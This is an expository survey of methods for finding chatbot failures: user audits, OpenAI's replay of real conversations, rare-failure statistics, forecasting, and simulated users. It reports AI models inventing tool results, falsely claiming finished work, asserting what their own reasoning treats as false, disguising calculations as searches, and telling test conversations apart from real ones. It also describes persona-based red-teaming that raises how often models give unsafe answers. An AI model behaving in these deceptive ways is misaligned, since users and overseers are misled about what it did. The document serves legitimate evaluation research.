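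One person can show that a failure exists, whether or not she is typical of users. A small group is much less suitable for setting criteria or deciding which failures to fix first, because other people might choose differently. Samiksha's five organisations, for example, disagreed about what a good answer was. One favoured reassurance, even if it was slightly optimistic, while another wanted complete facts with references. Community health workers reportedly liked short answers, and patients preferred longer ones.

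Organisations can raise the concerns of people who would never sign up for a study. But the organisations in Samiksha said their impressions couldn't replace what users had to say. For example, a women's health charity may know its clients well but not know what they would ask when nobody from the charity is listening.

Asking more people and taking the majority view can make things worse for small groups. WeAudit used 84 paid workers to check the students' reports. On average, about 80% said they understood why the reporter saw a harm. But every member of the research team understood a few reports that most of the workers didn't. The researchers suspect that these reports came from members of groups that were poorly represented among the workers. It would be better to respond to a low score by asking the reporter for an explanation than by discarding the report. Practitioners who read the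 forum discussions also found them more useful than votes when people disagreed, because the participants gave their reasons.

### Paying for the work

Companies benefit when users find faults, but in everyday audits the users usually get nothing. Planned projects can also leave some work unpaid. Samiksha paid its data workers 10 rupees for each question-writing task and 20 for each rating task, but it didn't pay the five organisations. Its researchers plan to develop a way to pay them. The South Korean participants received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours.

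Paying for each finding would be unfair, because much of the effort leads nowhere. WeAudit's students tried about five sets of prompts for every report they submitted, and some who wrote few reports produced ones that practitioners singled out as valuable. Paying for each prompt would let people earn more by typing anything. An hourly rate would avoid both problems, and although it would mean paying some people who find nothing, companies already accept that with their own testers.

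### From a report to a repeatable test

Developers may not be able to act on what users tell them. Dozens of WeAudit's reports were hard to interpret, possibly because the site didn't ask where someone would use the images. Even a clear report describes only what one person saw on one day. All ten practitioners who reviewed the reports found them useful, but they were imagining how they might use them, and the study didn't track whether any report led to a product change.

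A developer could make such a report more useful by turning it into a test. The hypothetical steps below do this for F17's complaint about the Pakistani and Indian images.

The developer would first have to reproduce the problem. Image generators give different results each time, and F17 may have come from an unlucky batch. The developer would generate 100 new images for each prompt, pair each image from one prompt with an image from the other, and ask people who can't see the prompts which image in each pair is better. If quality doesn't differ, the Pakistani image should lose about 50 times, and usually between 40 and 60. Losing 75 times would be strong evidence of a problem. The images must be new because users try several comparisons and report the one that looks worst. Someone who tries 20 harmless comparisons has a good chance of finding one that looks suspicious.

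The developer then needs a criterion for the test. "Unfair" is too vague for a stranger to apply, but users also describe on the report form what the images would look like if the problem were fixed. F17 might answer that the Pakistani faces should be as sharp as the Indian ones. The developer could turn this into a rule about blur and distorted features, and ask F17 whether it captures the complaint. Poor clothing would need a separate rule, since a sharp picture can still contain a stereotype. Both sets should also have to meet a minimum standard, because otherwise the developer could pass by making the Indian images worse. The wording may need another revision later, as people often change their criteria once they start grading.

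The developer can then vary the prompt to see whether the problem is limited to one phrase. They might try "a Pakistani doctor", "a family in Lahore", or the original words in Urdu, and might compare Pakistan with Bangladesh as well as India. It helps to withhold some variations from the engineers who make the repair, so that they can't fix only the prompts in the test.

Finally, the developer runs the same test on each new version of the model. The practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed wanted to do this. One asked whether, after a fix, she could replay a successful attack under the same conditions. To make that possible, the record has to include the full exchange, its context, the reasons for calling the result a failure, and the versions of all the software involved. If an AI program judges the results and someone updates it between runs, the model may seem to have improved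 when only the judge has changed.

Samiksha's questions need less of this work because they were written as test items from the start. A developer could ask every new model the question about papaya leaves, provided a doctor had helped decide what a safe answer must contain.

None of this obliges a company to fix anything. One practitioner said the company could use users' surprise at a WeAudit report to see what people might react to on Twitter, so developers could deal with that first. A harm that affects a small group and doesn't surprise its members would then come last. Deng and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that users may also need ways to put pressure on companies without going through company staff.

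### Whether users find more than experts

The Twitter and image-captioning cases are the closest thing here to a direct comparison between users and company testers, because users found problems after a company had already looked for them. But the users had far more time and pictures than the testers. In Feffer and colleagues' comparison of experts with crowdworkers, the experts had more time, and crowdworkers aren't necessarily target users.

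None of the four later studies gave experts and users the same task. Samiksha compared its human raters with two AI models acting as judges. The two models' ratings had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with the human ratings. The AI judges gave nearly everything a high score, while the people were more critical of missing information and subtle errors. The study can't show which ratings were more accurate, because the researchers deliberately wrote no reference answers and no doctors rated the same replies.

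A fair comparison wouldn't be very difficult. Researchers could give 20 people with diabetes and 20 specialists the same chatbot for the same number of hours, then ask a separate panel of patients and doctors to judge the findings without knowing who made them. The two groups would probably find different problems. The specialists might catch a wrong insulin dose, and the patients might notice that the meal plan assumes they can afford salmon.

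## The case for replaying real conversations

Expert testers and target users both have to think of something to ask, whereas replay uses questions that people have already asked for their own reasons. A developer gives a new model the opening of a past conversation and examines its answer. OpenAI calls its version Deployment Simulation. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) summarizes the method, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full.

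### How a replay works

To test a candidate model before release, OpenAI picks messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, so requests that are common in real use are also common in the test. Suppose a tenant asked how to answer an eviction notice, and then asked how many days she had to reply. If OpenAI picks her second message, it keeps the conversation through that message and deletes the old model's reply and everything after it. The candidate model then writes a new reply.

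An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and OpenAI adds any that matter to its existing list. OpenAI then finalises the grading instructions for each item, and another model uses them to grade the replies. If the grader finds that the model falsely claims to have finished work in 20 of 100,000 replies, OpenAI forecasts the same rate for the released model. After the release, OpenAI grades a sample of real replies with the same instructions and compares the two rates.

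This last step makes replay better than red-teaming for measuring prevalence, because later experience can prove a forecast wrong. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi welcomed OpenAI's shift towards ordinary traffic. He doesn't much mind if someone can trick a model into hateful statements, as long as such statements are rare in practice.

Replay also makes tests harder for a model to recognise, which matters because a model may behave differently when it recognises one. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations from each standard test as tests, mainly because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or looking for help with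 schoolwork.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all with the "Thinking" versions of four GPT-5 models. They tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results.

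The strictest test was on GPT-5.4. The researchers publicly registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the team worked out retrospectively what the method would have predicted.

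Across the three models, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would have been about 15 or 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

OpenAI also compared replay with its existing test, which uses difficult prompts taken from conversations where earlier models had misbehaved. When the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* listed the 92% figure among its key points, but both percentages come from just 13 cases, only four of which involved GPT-5.4. Replay got 12 right and the difficult prompts got seven. In three of the 13 cases, one for each new model,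 the difficult prompts had produced no extremist content from either the old model or the new one, and the researchers counted this as a wrong prediction. These three cases account for half of the existing test's mistakes.

Replay did less well against a much simpler forecast, that each behaviour would be as common in the new model as in the last one. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better on average. It was closer for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed a lot, and did worse where rates had barely moved. This is still useful because a developer mainly wants warning of large changes, although the developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change.

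The case for replay over difficult prompts also depends on the version of the GPT-5.4 forecasts. In March, replay's forecasts were better than those from difficult prompts by a margin that could easily have been chance, while the revised April ones were clearly better. Williams and colleagues then found a mistake that had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were. Correcting it weakened the result again, and they say the final figure shouldn't count as confirmation.

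The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results from Williams and colleagues, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have finished work it hasn't done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
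| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method correctly predicted that invented tool results would triple. It also predicted that false statements of the kind in the second row would halve, but they became a fifth more common.

The behaviour in the last row, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", first appeared in GPT-5.1. Someone who asked for help with a travel budget might think the model had looked up prices when it had only done a sum. Logs from earlier models couldn't have contained this behaviour, but a replay could reveal it because the new model writes new replies. Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught it before release. But they ran this check afterwards, and calculator hacking was the only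 significant new misbehaviour they knew of in these releases, so the result is little evidence of what else an audit might miss. For GPT-5.4, the forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. The researchers attribute this and most of their other large errors more to differences between the simulation and the live product than to changes in what users asked.

OpenAI has since used the method for other releases. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. The company considered this rate low enough to meet its safety standard. It also acknowledged that it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. If this keeps happening, replay will lose much of its advantage over tests that make no forecast.

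OpenAI tested its own method on its own models, using private data and one of its own models as the grader. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts publicly, reported unfavorable results, and disclosed a copying error whose correction made replay look worse. This is good reason to believe they reported the trial honestly, but nobody outside the company can repeat it.

### What the grader looks for

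The comparison with difficult prompts covered only disallowed content. Some users get that content because they asked for it, so it is only partly related to the failures that affect users. The behaviours in the table matter more to ordinary users. For example, someone who wrongly believes that a model has finished checking a contract may sign it.

Many ordinary mistakes don't clearly fit any of the 20 behaviours. Caldass's visa answer might count as presenting incomplete information as complete, but only if the grader knew about the ESTA. The bromide reply the physicians received would probably have passed, because it did say that context matters. Replay gives a developer realistic questions, but someone still has to decide what counts as a bad answer, and a narrow list misses failures here just as it does in red-teaming.

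OpenAI could easily extend the list by applying new grading instructions to the same replies. A doctor could write instructions for grading advice about replacing ingredients, and patients could write them for advice that assumes people have more money than they do. Harms that don't show up in the text are harder to cover.

OpenAI tests for factual errors separately, using past conversations in which users reported one. It checks whether a new model's reply contains any error and whether it repeats the reported one, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The test covers ordinary mistakes, but only in conversations where someone noticed one. OpenAI warns that the resulting error rates are much higher than those in normal use.

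### The arithmetic of rare failures

A random sample may contain no examples of a rare failure. If p is the chance that one reply contains the failure, the chance that n independent replies all avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs at that rate has a 63% chance of appearing in a sample of 200,000 replies, and raising the chance to 95% takes about 600,000. One example is also not enough to estimate a rate, because a failure that appears once in 200,000 replies could plausibly have a true rate five times higher or many times lower.

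If the sample contains no failures, the developer can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. The usual limit is the rate p at which a sample of n replies would have only a 5% chance of containing no failures. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a value very close to 3/n when p is small. Any higher rate would probably have produced at least one failure, so 3/n is an upper limit with 95% confidence. For 200,000 replies with no failures, the limit is 3 in 200,000, or about 1 in 67,000.

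ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. If these rates applied to all of those messages, a failure at the 1 in 200,000 floor would happen 13,000 times a day. A sample of 200,000 with no failures would be compatible with as many as 39,000 failures a day.

A failure that occurs once in 10 million messages would happen about 260 times a day. It would have a 2% chance of appearing in a sample of 200,000 replies and less than a 10% chance in a sample of a million. A developer would need about 30 million replies for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Missing the failure hardly matters if it wastes a minute of someone's time, but if it puts people in hospital, 260 cases a day would be a disaster that replay would probably not have predicted.

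These calculations also assume that the grader makes no mistakes. A grader that catches only half of the failures doubles the number of replies needed. False alarms can be worse. If a failure occurs once in 200,000 replies and the grader wrongly marks one good reply in 10,000, it would produce about 20 false alarms for every real case. The number of marked replies would then be almost useless for estimating how often the failure occurs. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-5.6 system card that its labels may be imprecise, especially for rare behaviours.

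Finding a new kind of failure is harder than counting a known one. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They assumed the audit would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times. But a kind could appear fewer than ten times by chance, and there might be several kinds, so the audit ruled out only new misbehaviour more common than about 1 in 35,000 conversations.

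A developer can sample fewer replies by concentrating on conversations where failures are likely. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million messages overall, but only in the 1% that concern diet or medicine. Within that 1%, it occurs once in 100,000 messages, so sampling 300,000 replies would give a 95% chance of finding it. Multiplying the rate found there by 1% then gives the overall rate. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for future versions, and OpenAI has built a tool called LASER that uses classifiers and reasoning models to choose which conversations are most worth evaluating. However, the developer may look in the wrong place. For example, a sample of medical questions would miss failures that occur only in answers about visas.

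### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Another approach is to predict rare failures from a small test in which none has occurred. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this by measuring each question's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a reply to it will show the failure. A model can answer the same question differently each time. If the chance of failure is 1 in 10,000, a tester who asks once will almost certainly see nothing wrong, but the question is still riskier than one with a chance of 1 in a billion.

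Much of the risk comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of questions will usually include more extreme ones. Jones and colleagues found that these highest probabilities tend to grow in a regular way as the set gets larger. They measure the growth in a small set and assume it continues in larger sets.

Suppose the riskiest question in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, or 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴. With ten times as many questions, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another third, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. The riskiest question in 100,000 would then produce the bad answer about once in 60 attempts, although nobody has asked it yet. To make this prediction, the researchers convert each probability p to −log(−log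 p), which forms a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of questions. They fit the line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it.

If pᵢ is the estimated probability of a bad answer to question i, the chance that at least one of n questions gets a bad answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This is the earlier formula with a separate probability for each question. The overall risk can therefore be large even when each probability is small.

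Nobody could ask each question a million times to measure such small chances. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead calculated the chance of one particular harmful sentence from the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next piece of text. This takes little computation, but it leaves out every reply that gives the same instructions in different words. In a smaller experiment, they generated 100 or 500 replies to each question and checked them for a keyword.

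They mainly tested whether models would explain how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. They also tested a setting without attackers, where they gave a model roles such as health assistant and asked it multiple-choice questions about whether to seek power. The forecasts were fairly accurate there too, but a multiple-choice answer may not show what a model would do in a real conversation.

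The method assumes that future users will ask the same mix of questions as the test contains, and that the riskiest questions will keep following the line. Both assumptions could fail for something like bromide poisoning. If a model gave dangerous advice only to people who wanted to replace chloride, and no question in the test resembled that case, researchers could not detect the problem from the ten highest values. The forecast also depends heavily on which ten questions are the riskiest, and researchers must know in advance what kind of bad answer to look for.

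Jones and colleagues never made predictions for a set more than 1,000 times larger than their test set. One day of ChatGPT's traffic is 13,000 times larger than a set of 200,000 replayed messages. The trend may well continue that far, but checking was impractical for them because it would have required generating millions to billions of questions.

### Privacy and consent

Replay requires a company to process conversations that people thought of as private. In its trial, OpenAI used only conversations from people who allowed it to use their data to improve its models. It automatically removed account identifiers and other identifying details beforehand and published only totals.

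These precautions seem reasonable, but people may still not have agreed to this particular use. The tenant may have accepted a general setting about improving models without imagining that later models would answer her questions about eviction again. Even with her name removed, a neighbour could probably recognise her if she described an unusual illness and a dispute with a well-known landlord.

Stronger privacy protection also leaves more people out of the test. OpenAI excluded Temporary Chats, which someone might choose for a question about a sexually transmitted infection. It also excluded Enterprise customers and, for technical reasons, any conversation with an attached file, such as a tenant's questions about a lease she uploaded. The forecasts can't show whether failures are more or less common in these conversations.

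### What outside evaluators can use

Outsiders usually can't see a company's conversations with users, so the company that sells a model has the best evidence about how it behaves with them. Companies can't share these conversations with each other either. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outsiders could instead replay conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. WildChat's users explicitly agreed to have their conversations published, which makes consent less of a problem but may also have discouraged them from discussing sensitive matters.

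Replaying WildChat conversations produced fairly good forecasts, although there was little reason to expect this. The conversations were two to three years old, and WildChat's users were unusual. About two thirds of the conversations in the researchers' sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three GPT-5 models, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would perform better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

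The results were worst for some of the failures that users encounter most. Sheahan and Carroll, who included two more models, picked out six behaviours connected with tool use and longer tasks, such as inventing tool results and falsely claiming to have finished work. The errors for these six were about 37 times larger than for the other behaviours. This is a serious weakness because four of the six were also the most common behaviours that Williams and colleagues measured in GPT-5.4.

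Outsiders face another disadvantage because companies usually hide a model's full reasoning. A grader that can read the reasoning may see that the model treated a statement as false before presenting it as true. When the grader couldn't read it, the average WildChat error for dishonesty and similar behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference could have been due to chance. The increase was larger for some behaviours, such as concealing uncertainty.

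An outsider also can't tell how accurate a WildChat forecast is. OpenAI could measure the errors only because it had private conversations to compare the forecasts with. The error might be larger for another company's model, particularly since WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's older models.

Sheahan and Carroll nevertheless tried WildChat on 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial test conversations, the two methods produced nearly the same ranking. They aren't sure why, since Petri is designed to test for much more serious misbehaviour, but they suggest that both methods may be measuring common faults, such as made-up facts. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Using a different judge barely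 changed the ranking, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

They propose that companies check newer public collections against their private data and publish the results. This would give outsiders better material without exposing anybody's conversations, though outsiders would still have to trust the companies' checks.

### One answer at a time

Replay is harder when a model acts as well as talks. If someone asked an older model to tidy up her files or send an email, OpenAI can't safely let an unreleased model repeat the task on the real system, because the replay could cause the damage it is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses instead. At first, a model that compared real and imitated work mistook the imitation for real work only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitator the original conversation, a copy of the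 code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to online services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

That experiment used coding work by OpenAI's own employees. The company later used the same approach to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor on internal coding tasks, and forecast that Astra would have about half as many serious problems. It warned that the forecast did not directly measure safety for outside users, who use the models differently.

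Even in an ordinary chat, replay tests only the next reply. Suppose OpenAI replayed the bromide conversation with a model that asked what the man wanted the substitute for. The grader would see a sensible question, but the man wouldn't be there to answer it, so nobody would learn whether the model would have understood his answer or warned him in time.

The earlier replies also come from an older model. If that model was cautious, the new one starts from a cautious conversation, even if it would have encouraged the user from the beginning. A failure that builds up over many messages might also contain no single reply that looks bad enough to count.

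Williams and colleagues say that simulating several replies in preliminary experiments didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts. That suggests a single reply may be enough to estimate overall rates for the behaviours they tracked, but it's weaker evidence that one reply would reveal failures that occur only in a few very long conversations. OpenAI also tests how its models handle mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in extended conversations with a simulated user, because some problems appear only after many messages.

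## The case for simulated users

A simulated user can continue a conversation where replay has to stop. If a chatbot asks why the user wants a substitute for chloride, a language model playing the man with bromide poisoning can answer that he wants to eat it, and the tester can see whether the chatbot then warns him.

### How a simulated user works

A tester gives the simulated user a goal, such as finding something to replace table salt, and a persona, such as a retired man who reads a lot about nutrition. The tester also lists facts the user knows but shouldn't volunteer, such as his plan to cook with the substitute. If he mentioned this in his first message, the test couldn't show whether the chatbot would have asked. A stopping rule ends the conversation, for example when the user is satisfied or after 20 messages.

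*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared fairly simple simulated patients with people. GPT-4o played every simulated patient. It received a description of a medical case and instructions to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use everyday words, keep messages short and invent no symptoms. It wrote the first message, and a program passed messages between it and the chatbot under test. The conversation ended once the simulated patient had answered two questions, about what care it needed and which conditions it suspected.

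*AUTOSIM* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) describes a more elaborate design that simulates someone searching for information. It tracks the searcher's satisfaction, frustration and patience. Before each turn, a separate component decides what the searcher does next, such as rephrasing the request, clicking on a result, answering the chatbot's question or giving up.

### What simulation makes possible

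Simulated conversations are quick to produce in large numbers. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) reports 37,200 simulated tests of whether a chatbot could follow medical flowcharts with patients who had different conditions and ways of talking. The chatbot followed them correctly 99.1% of the time. By comparison, Bean and colleagues needed nearly eight weeks to collect 2,400 responses from people.

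A developer can also test two versions of a chatbot with the same simulated user, which starts every conversation from the same facts. A real person who has already discussed a headache with one chatbot knows more when she talks to the next. The developer still has to run each conversation several times, because a language model's replies vary.

Testers can use simulated users without access to private logs or volunteers willing to be upset. They can simulate a suicidal crisis a thousand times without putting anyone at risk, whereas the South Korean students who tested chatbots for prejudice against themselves found even 45 minutes of testing distressing.

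Simulated users also make rare situations easier to study. Once a doctor has suggested testing for people who want to replace chloride, a developer can simulate hundreds of them, including some who explain their plan at once and others who mention it only when asked. But someone still has to think of the case first, as with an expert's list of risks.

### Personas as a source of tests

*PersonaTeaming*, by researchers from Apple and Carnegie Mellon University, builds on RainbowPlus, a program in which a language model rewrites harmful requests to fit a type of risk and a style of attack. It adds a persona to the instructions to get more varied tests. Ordinary users' personas include details such as age, religion and wealth, while experts' personas emphasise professional background and skills. When the persona was a stay-at-home mother, for example, the model rewrote one request as a question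 about how to argue for keeping a gun at home for her family's safety despite legal restrictions.

The researchers wrote some of the personas and had a model generate others. For each request, the model generated a new persona and rated, from 0 to 1, how well it and the current one suited the request. The program kept the higher-scoring persona.

In tests on six models, RainbowPlus alone got an unsafe answer in 15.3% of attempts. Adding generated expert personas raised this to 22.3%, but generated ordinary-user personas raised it only to 16.0%. The two ordinary-user personas that the researchers wrote themselves did slightly worse than no persona. However, the generated ordinary-user personas produced the most varied wording. GPT-4o both rewrote the requests and judged the answers, so these rates partly depend on what GPT-4o classifies as unsafe.

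This is only weak evidence about user-side failures. The program began with requests for harmful material and counted a success when the model complied, so even the stay-at-home mother was a simulated attacker. She also sent only one prompt, so the test didn't cover how a user reacts to a reply. The same approach would be more useful if it started from ordinary requests. A developer could ask for the same medical advice in the words of a rural retiree and of someone still learning English, and check whether one of them got worse help.

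Eleven practitioners who evaluate or red-team AI systems also tried writing personas, and each was surprised by some of the resulting prompts. One had described a product designer, and the system wrote a request for a speech dismissing disabled people's needs so that the designer could spend less time on accessibility. Several practitioners used the system's suggestions to get past repetitive ideas, without following them closely.

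Most of the practitioners were also more willing to push towards harmful content when the persona was a fictional character than when it was themselves. One explained, "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back." A third-person persona is therefore easier on the tester, but it may also produce prompts that are less like what the tester would really ask.

The practitioners who edited the suggested prompts most had the most successful attacks, and those who wrote the most personas had the fewest. The result is tentative, with only 11 people, but it suggests that personas work better as a starting point than as a replacement for a tester. Everyone used the persona tool last, after practising with two other methods, so the study can't show how much the personas helped.

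One practitioner noticed that most prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group rather than a member speaking. *PersonaTeaming* recommends describing a person's circumstances, such as working nights or caring for a parent, instead of relying on assumptions about a group. It also recommends having a member of the community review or help write the persona when the stakes are high.

### How simulated customers differ from people

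A convincing persona is of limited use if the model playing it doesn't behave like a person. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with real people on an existing test, τ-bench. In this test, a customer has an errand, such as changing a flight or returning an order, and a chatbot tries to complete it within the company's rules. The researchers recruited 451 people and gave them the same 165 errands as 31 simulators. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.2 for both people and simulators. Each of three separate groups of people covered all the errands, so the researchers could also see how much people differed from one another.

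The researchers measured gaps in four aspects of customers' behaviour: their style, how much information they give at once, how they express and resolve uncertainty, and how they react when something goes wrong. The table shows an example of each.

| Behaviour | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Order numbers and similar details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
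| Messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that switch to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

People also wrote more short messages, at 29% of their total compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. They were more likely to complain about a fee, while simulated customers tended to politely suggest trying something else. The programs that counted these behaviours mostly looked for particular words and patterns, so they may have missed sarcasm or counted complaints that had nothing to do with the chatbot.

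Zhou and colleagues scored each behaviour by comparing the simulator's figure, M, with the human figure, H, using the formula 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H). A perfect match gives 100. For politeness, GPT-4o's 49.0% and the human 15.3% give about 48. Because the formula compares averages, a simulator could score 100 even if its simulated customers were all equally polite, while real customers vary widely.

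An overall index combined the four behaviour scores with two others, which measured how closely the chatbot's success rates and the customers' ratings matched. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while comparing the groups of people with each other gave a score of 92.7. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored slightly higher than GPT-5.

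These differences can make a chatbot look better than it is. The chatbot completed 63.6% of errands for people, but it completed more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". A customer who supplies every order number at the start and never loses patience doesn't test whether the chatbot can cope with one who leaves out order numbers and gets impatient. The study didn't change one behaviour at a time, so it can't show which of them made the errands easier.

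The fifth gap is in judging success. GPT-5.1 gave the conversations much higher ratings than people did for how human the chatbot seemed and whether they would use it again, but slightly lower ratings for whether the chatbot had completed the errand.

τ-bench's own scoring program, which checks whether the company's database ends up in the expected state, also disagreed with people. People considered the errand successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program failed. They considered it unsuccessful or only partly successful in a third of those that the program passed. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the program misses much of what customers care about. That is probably true, and later audits found faults in some of τ-bench's tasks and scoring. But some of the customers may have been wrong. Someone who never sees the database can leave happy with a booking for the wrong day, just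 as Caldass was happy with her answer about visas.

### Whether better instructions help

Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini simulate customers more realistically on 50 errands by adding their findings to its instructions. Some behaviours became more human, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the typical gap between the chatbot's success rate with simulated customers and with people grew from 18 to 29 percentage points. This was a small first attempt, and better instructions might work better.

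Zerhoudi and colleagues studied the problem in more detail with simulated searchers. Their default simulator wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real searchers. Better instructions easily corrected the length, in one case bringing the average to 11.0 words, but other differences remained. The default simulator often asked clarifying questions and gave feedback, as an assistant would, where a real searcher would have narrowed the request.

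To detect differences beyond length, the researchers trained a program to tell simulated messages from real ones. They scored it by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The program scored 0.88 against the default simulator, and no instructions to the simulator lowered the score much below 0.85. When the researchers gave the simulator real messages to imitate, the average length of its messages became almost exactly right, but the program's score rose to 0.94.

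Retraining the model worked much better. After the researchers trained a small open model on real searchers' messages, the program's score fell to 0.45. Three people also tried to tell which of two conversations was real. They spotted the default simulator in at least 28 of 30 trials, but the retrained one in no more than 11. Guessing would give about 15, so they seem to have found the retrained simulator more convincing than the real searchers.

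The retrained simulator also reflected failures more accurately. In one set of 116 requests, wording from real searchers and from the retrained simulator each found something relevant 14% of the time, compared with 57% for the default simulator. A developer using the default simulator would therefore have missed at least half of the failures. On an easier set of requests, no simulator was detectably misleading, so the problem was worst on the harder requests.

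However, the "real" searchers were the organisers of a research competition, who wrote the messages for its test conversations. The retrained simulator learned to write like them, and they may not write like members of the public.

Training a model to act as a user doesn't always work either. Zhou and colleagues tested four models that other researchers had trained for user simulation or human-like behaviour, and all four scored well below the best general-purpose models. One sometimes began by introducing itself as a customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues think these models struggled to follow complicated instructions for a role. Zerhoudi and colleagues' model may have done so much better because it had a narrower task and was trained on the same kind of conversation it was tested on.

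### A trial with 1,298 people

The comparison by Bean and colleagues is especially useful because it tested chatbots alone, with simulated patients, and with people. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, such as gallstones or a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right level of care for each. The five levels ranged from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might involve.

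The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, most often a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants imagined that they had the symptoms, chose a level of care, and named the conditions that influenced their choice. Each group produced 600 responses.

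| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using chatbots | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot did no better than the control group at choosing a level of care, and the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition.

Chatbots working alone had an easier task, because they received the whole scenario in writing. The scoring may also have helped them, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list. People named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a chatbot that gave a longer list had more chances of a match. But neither advantage explains why people did worse with a chatbot than without one.

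Part of the problem was that users left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the user added more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. One user given the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

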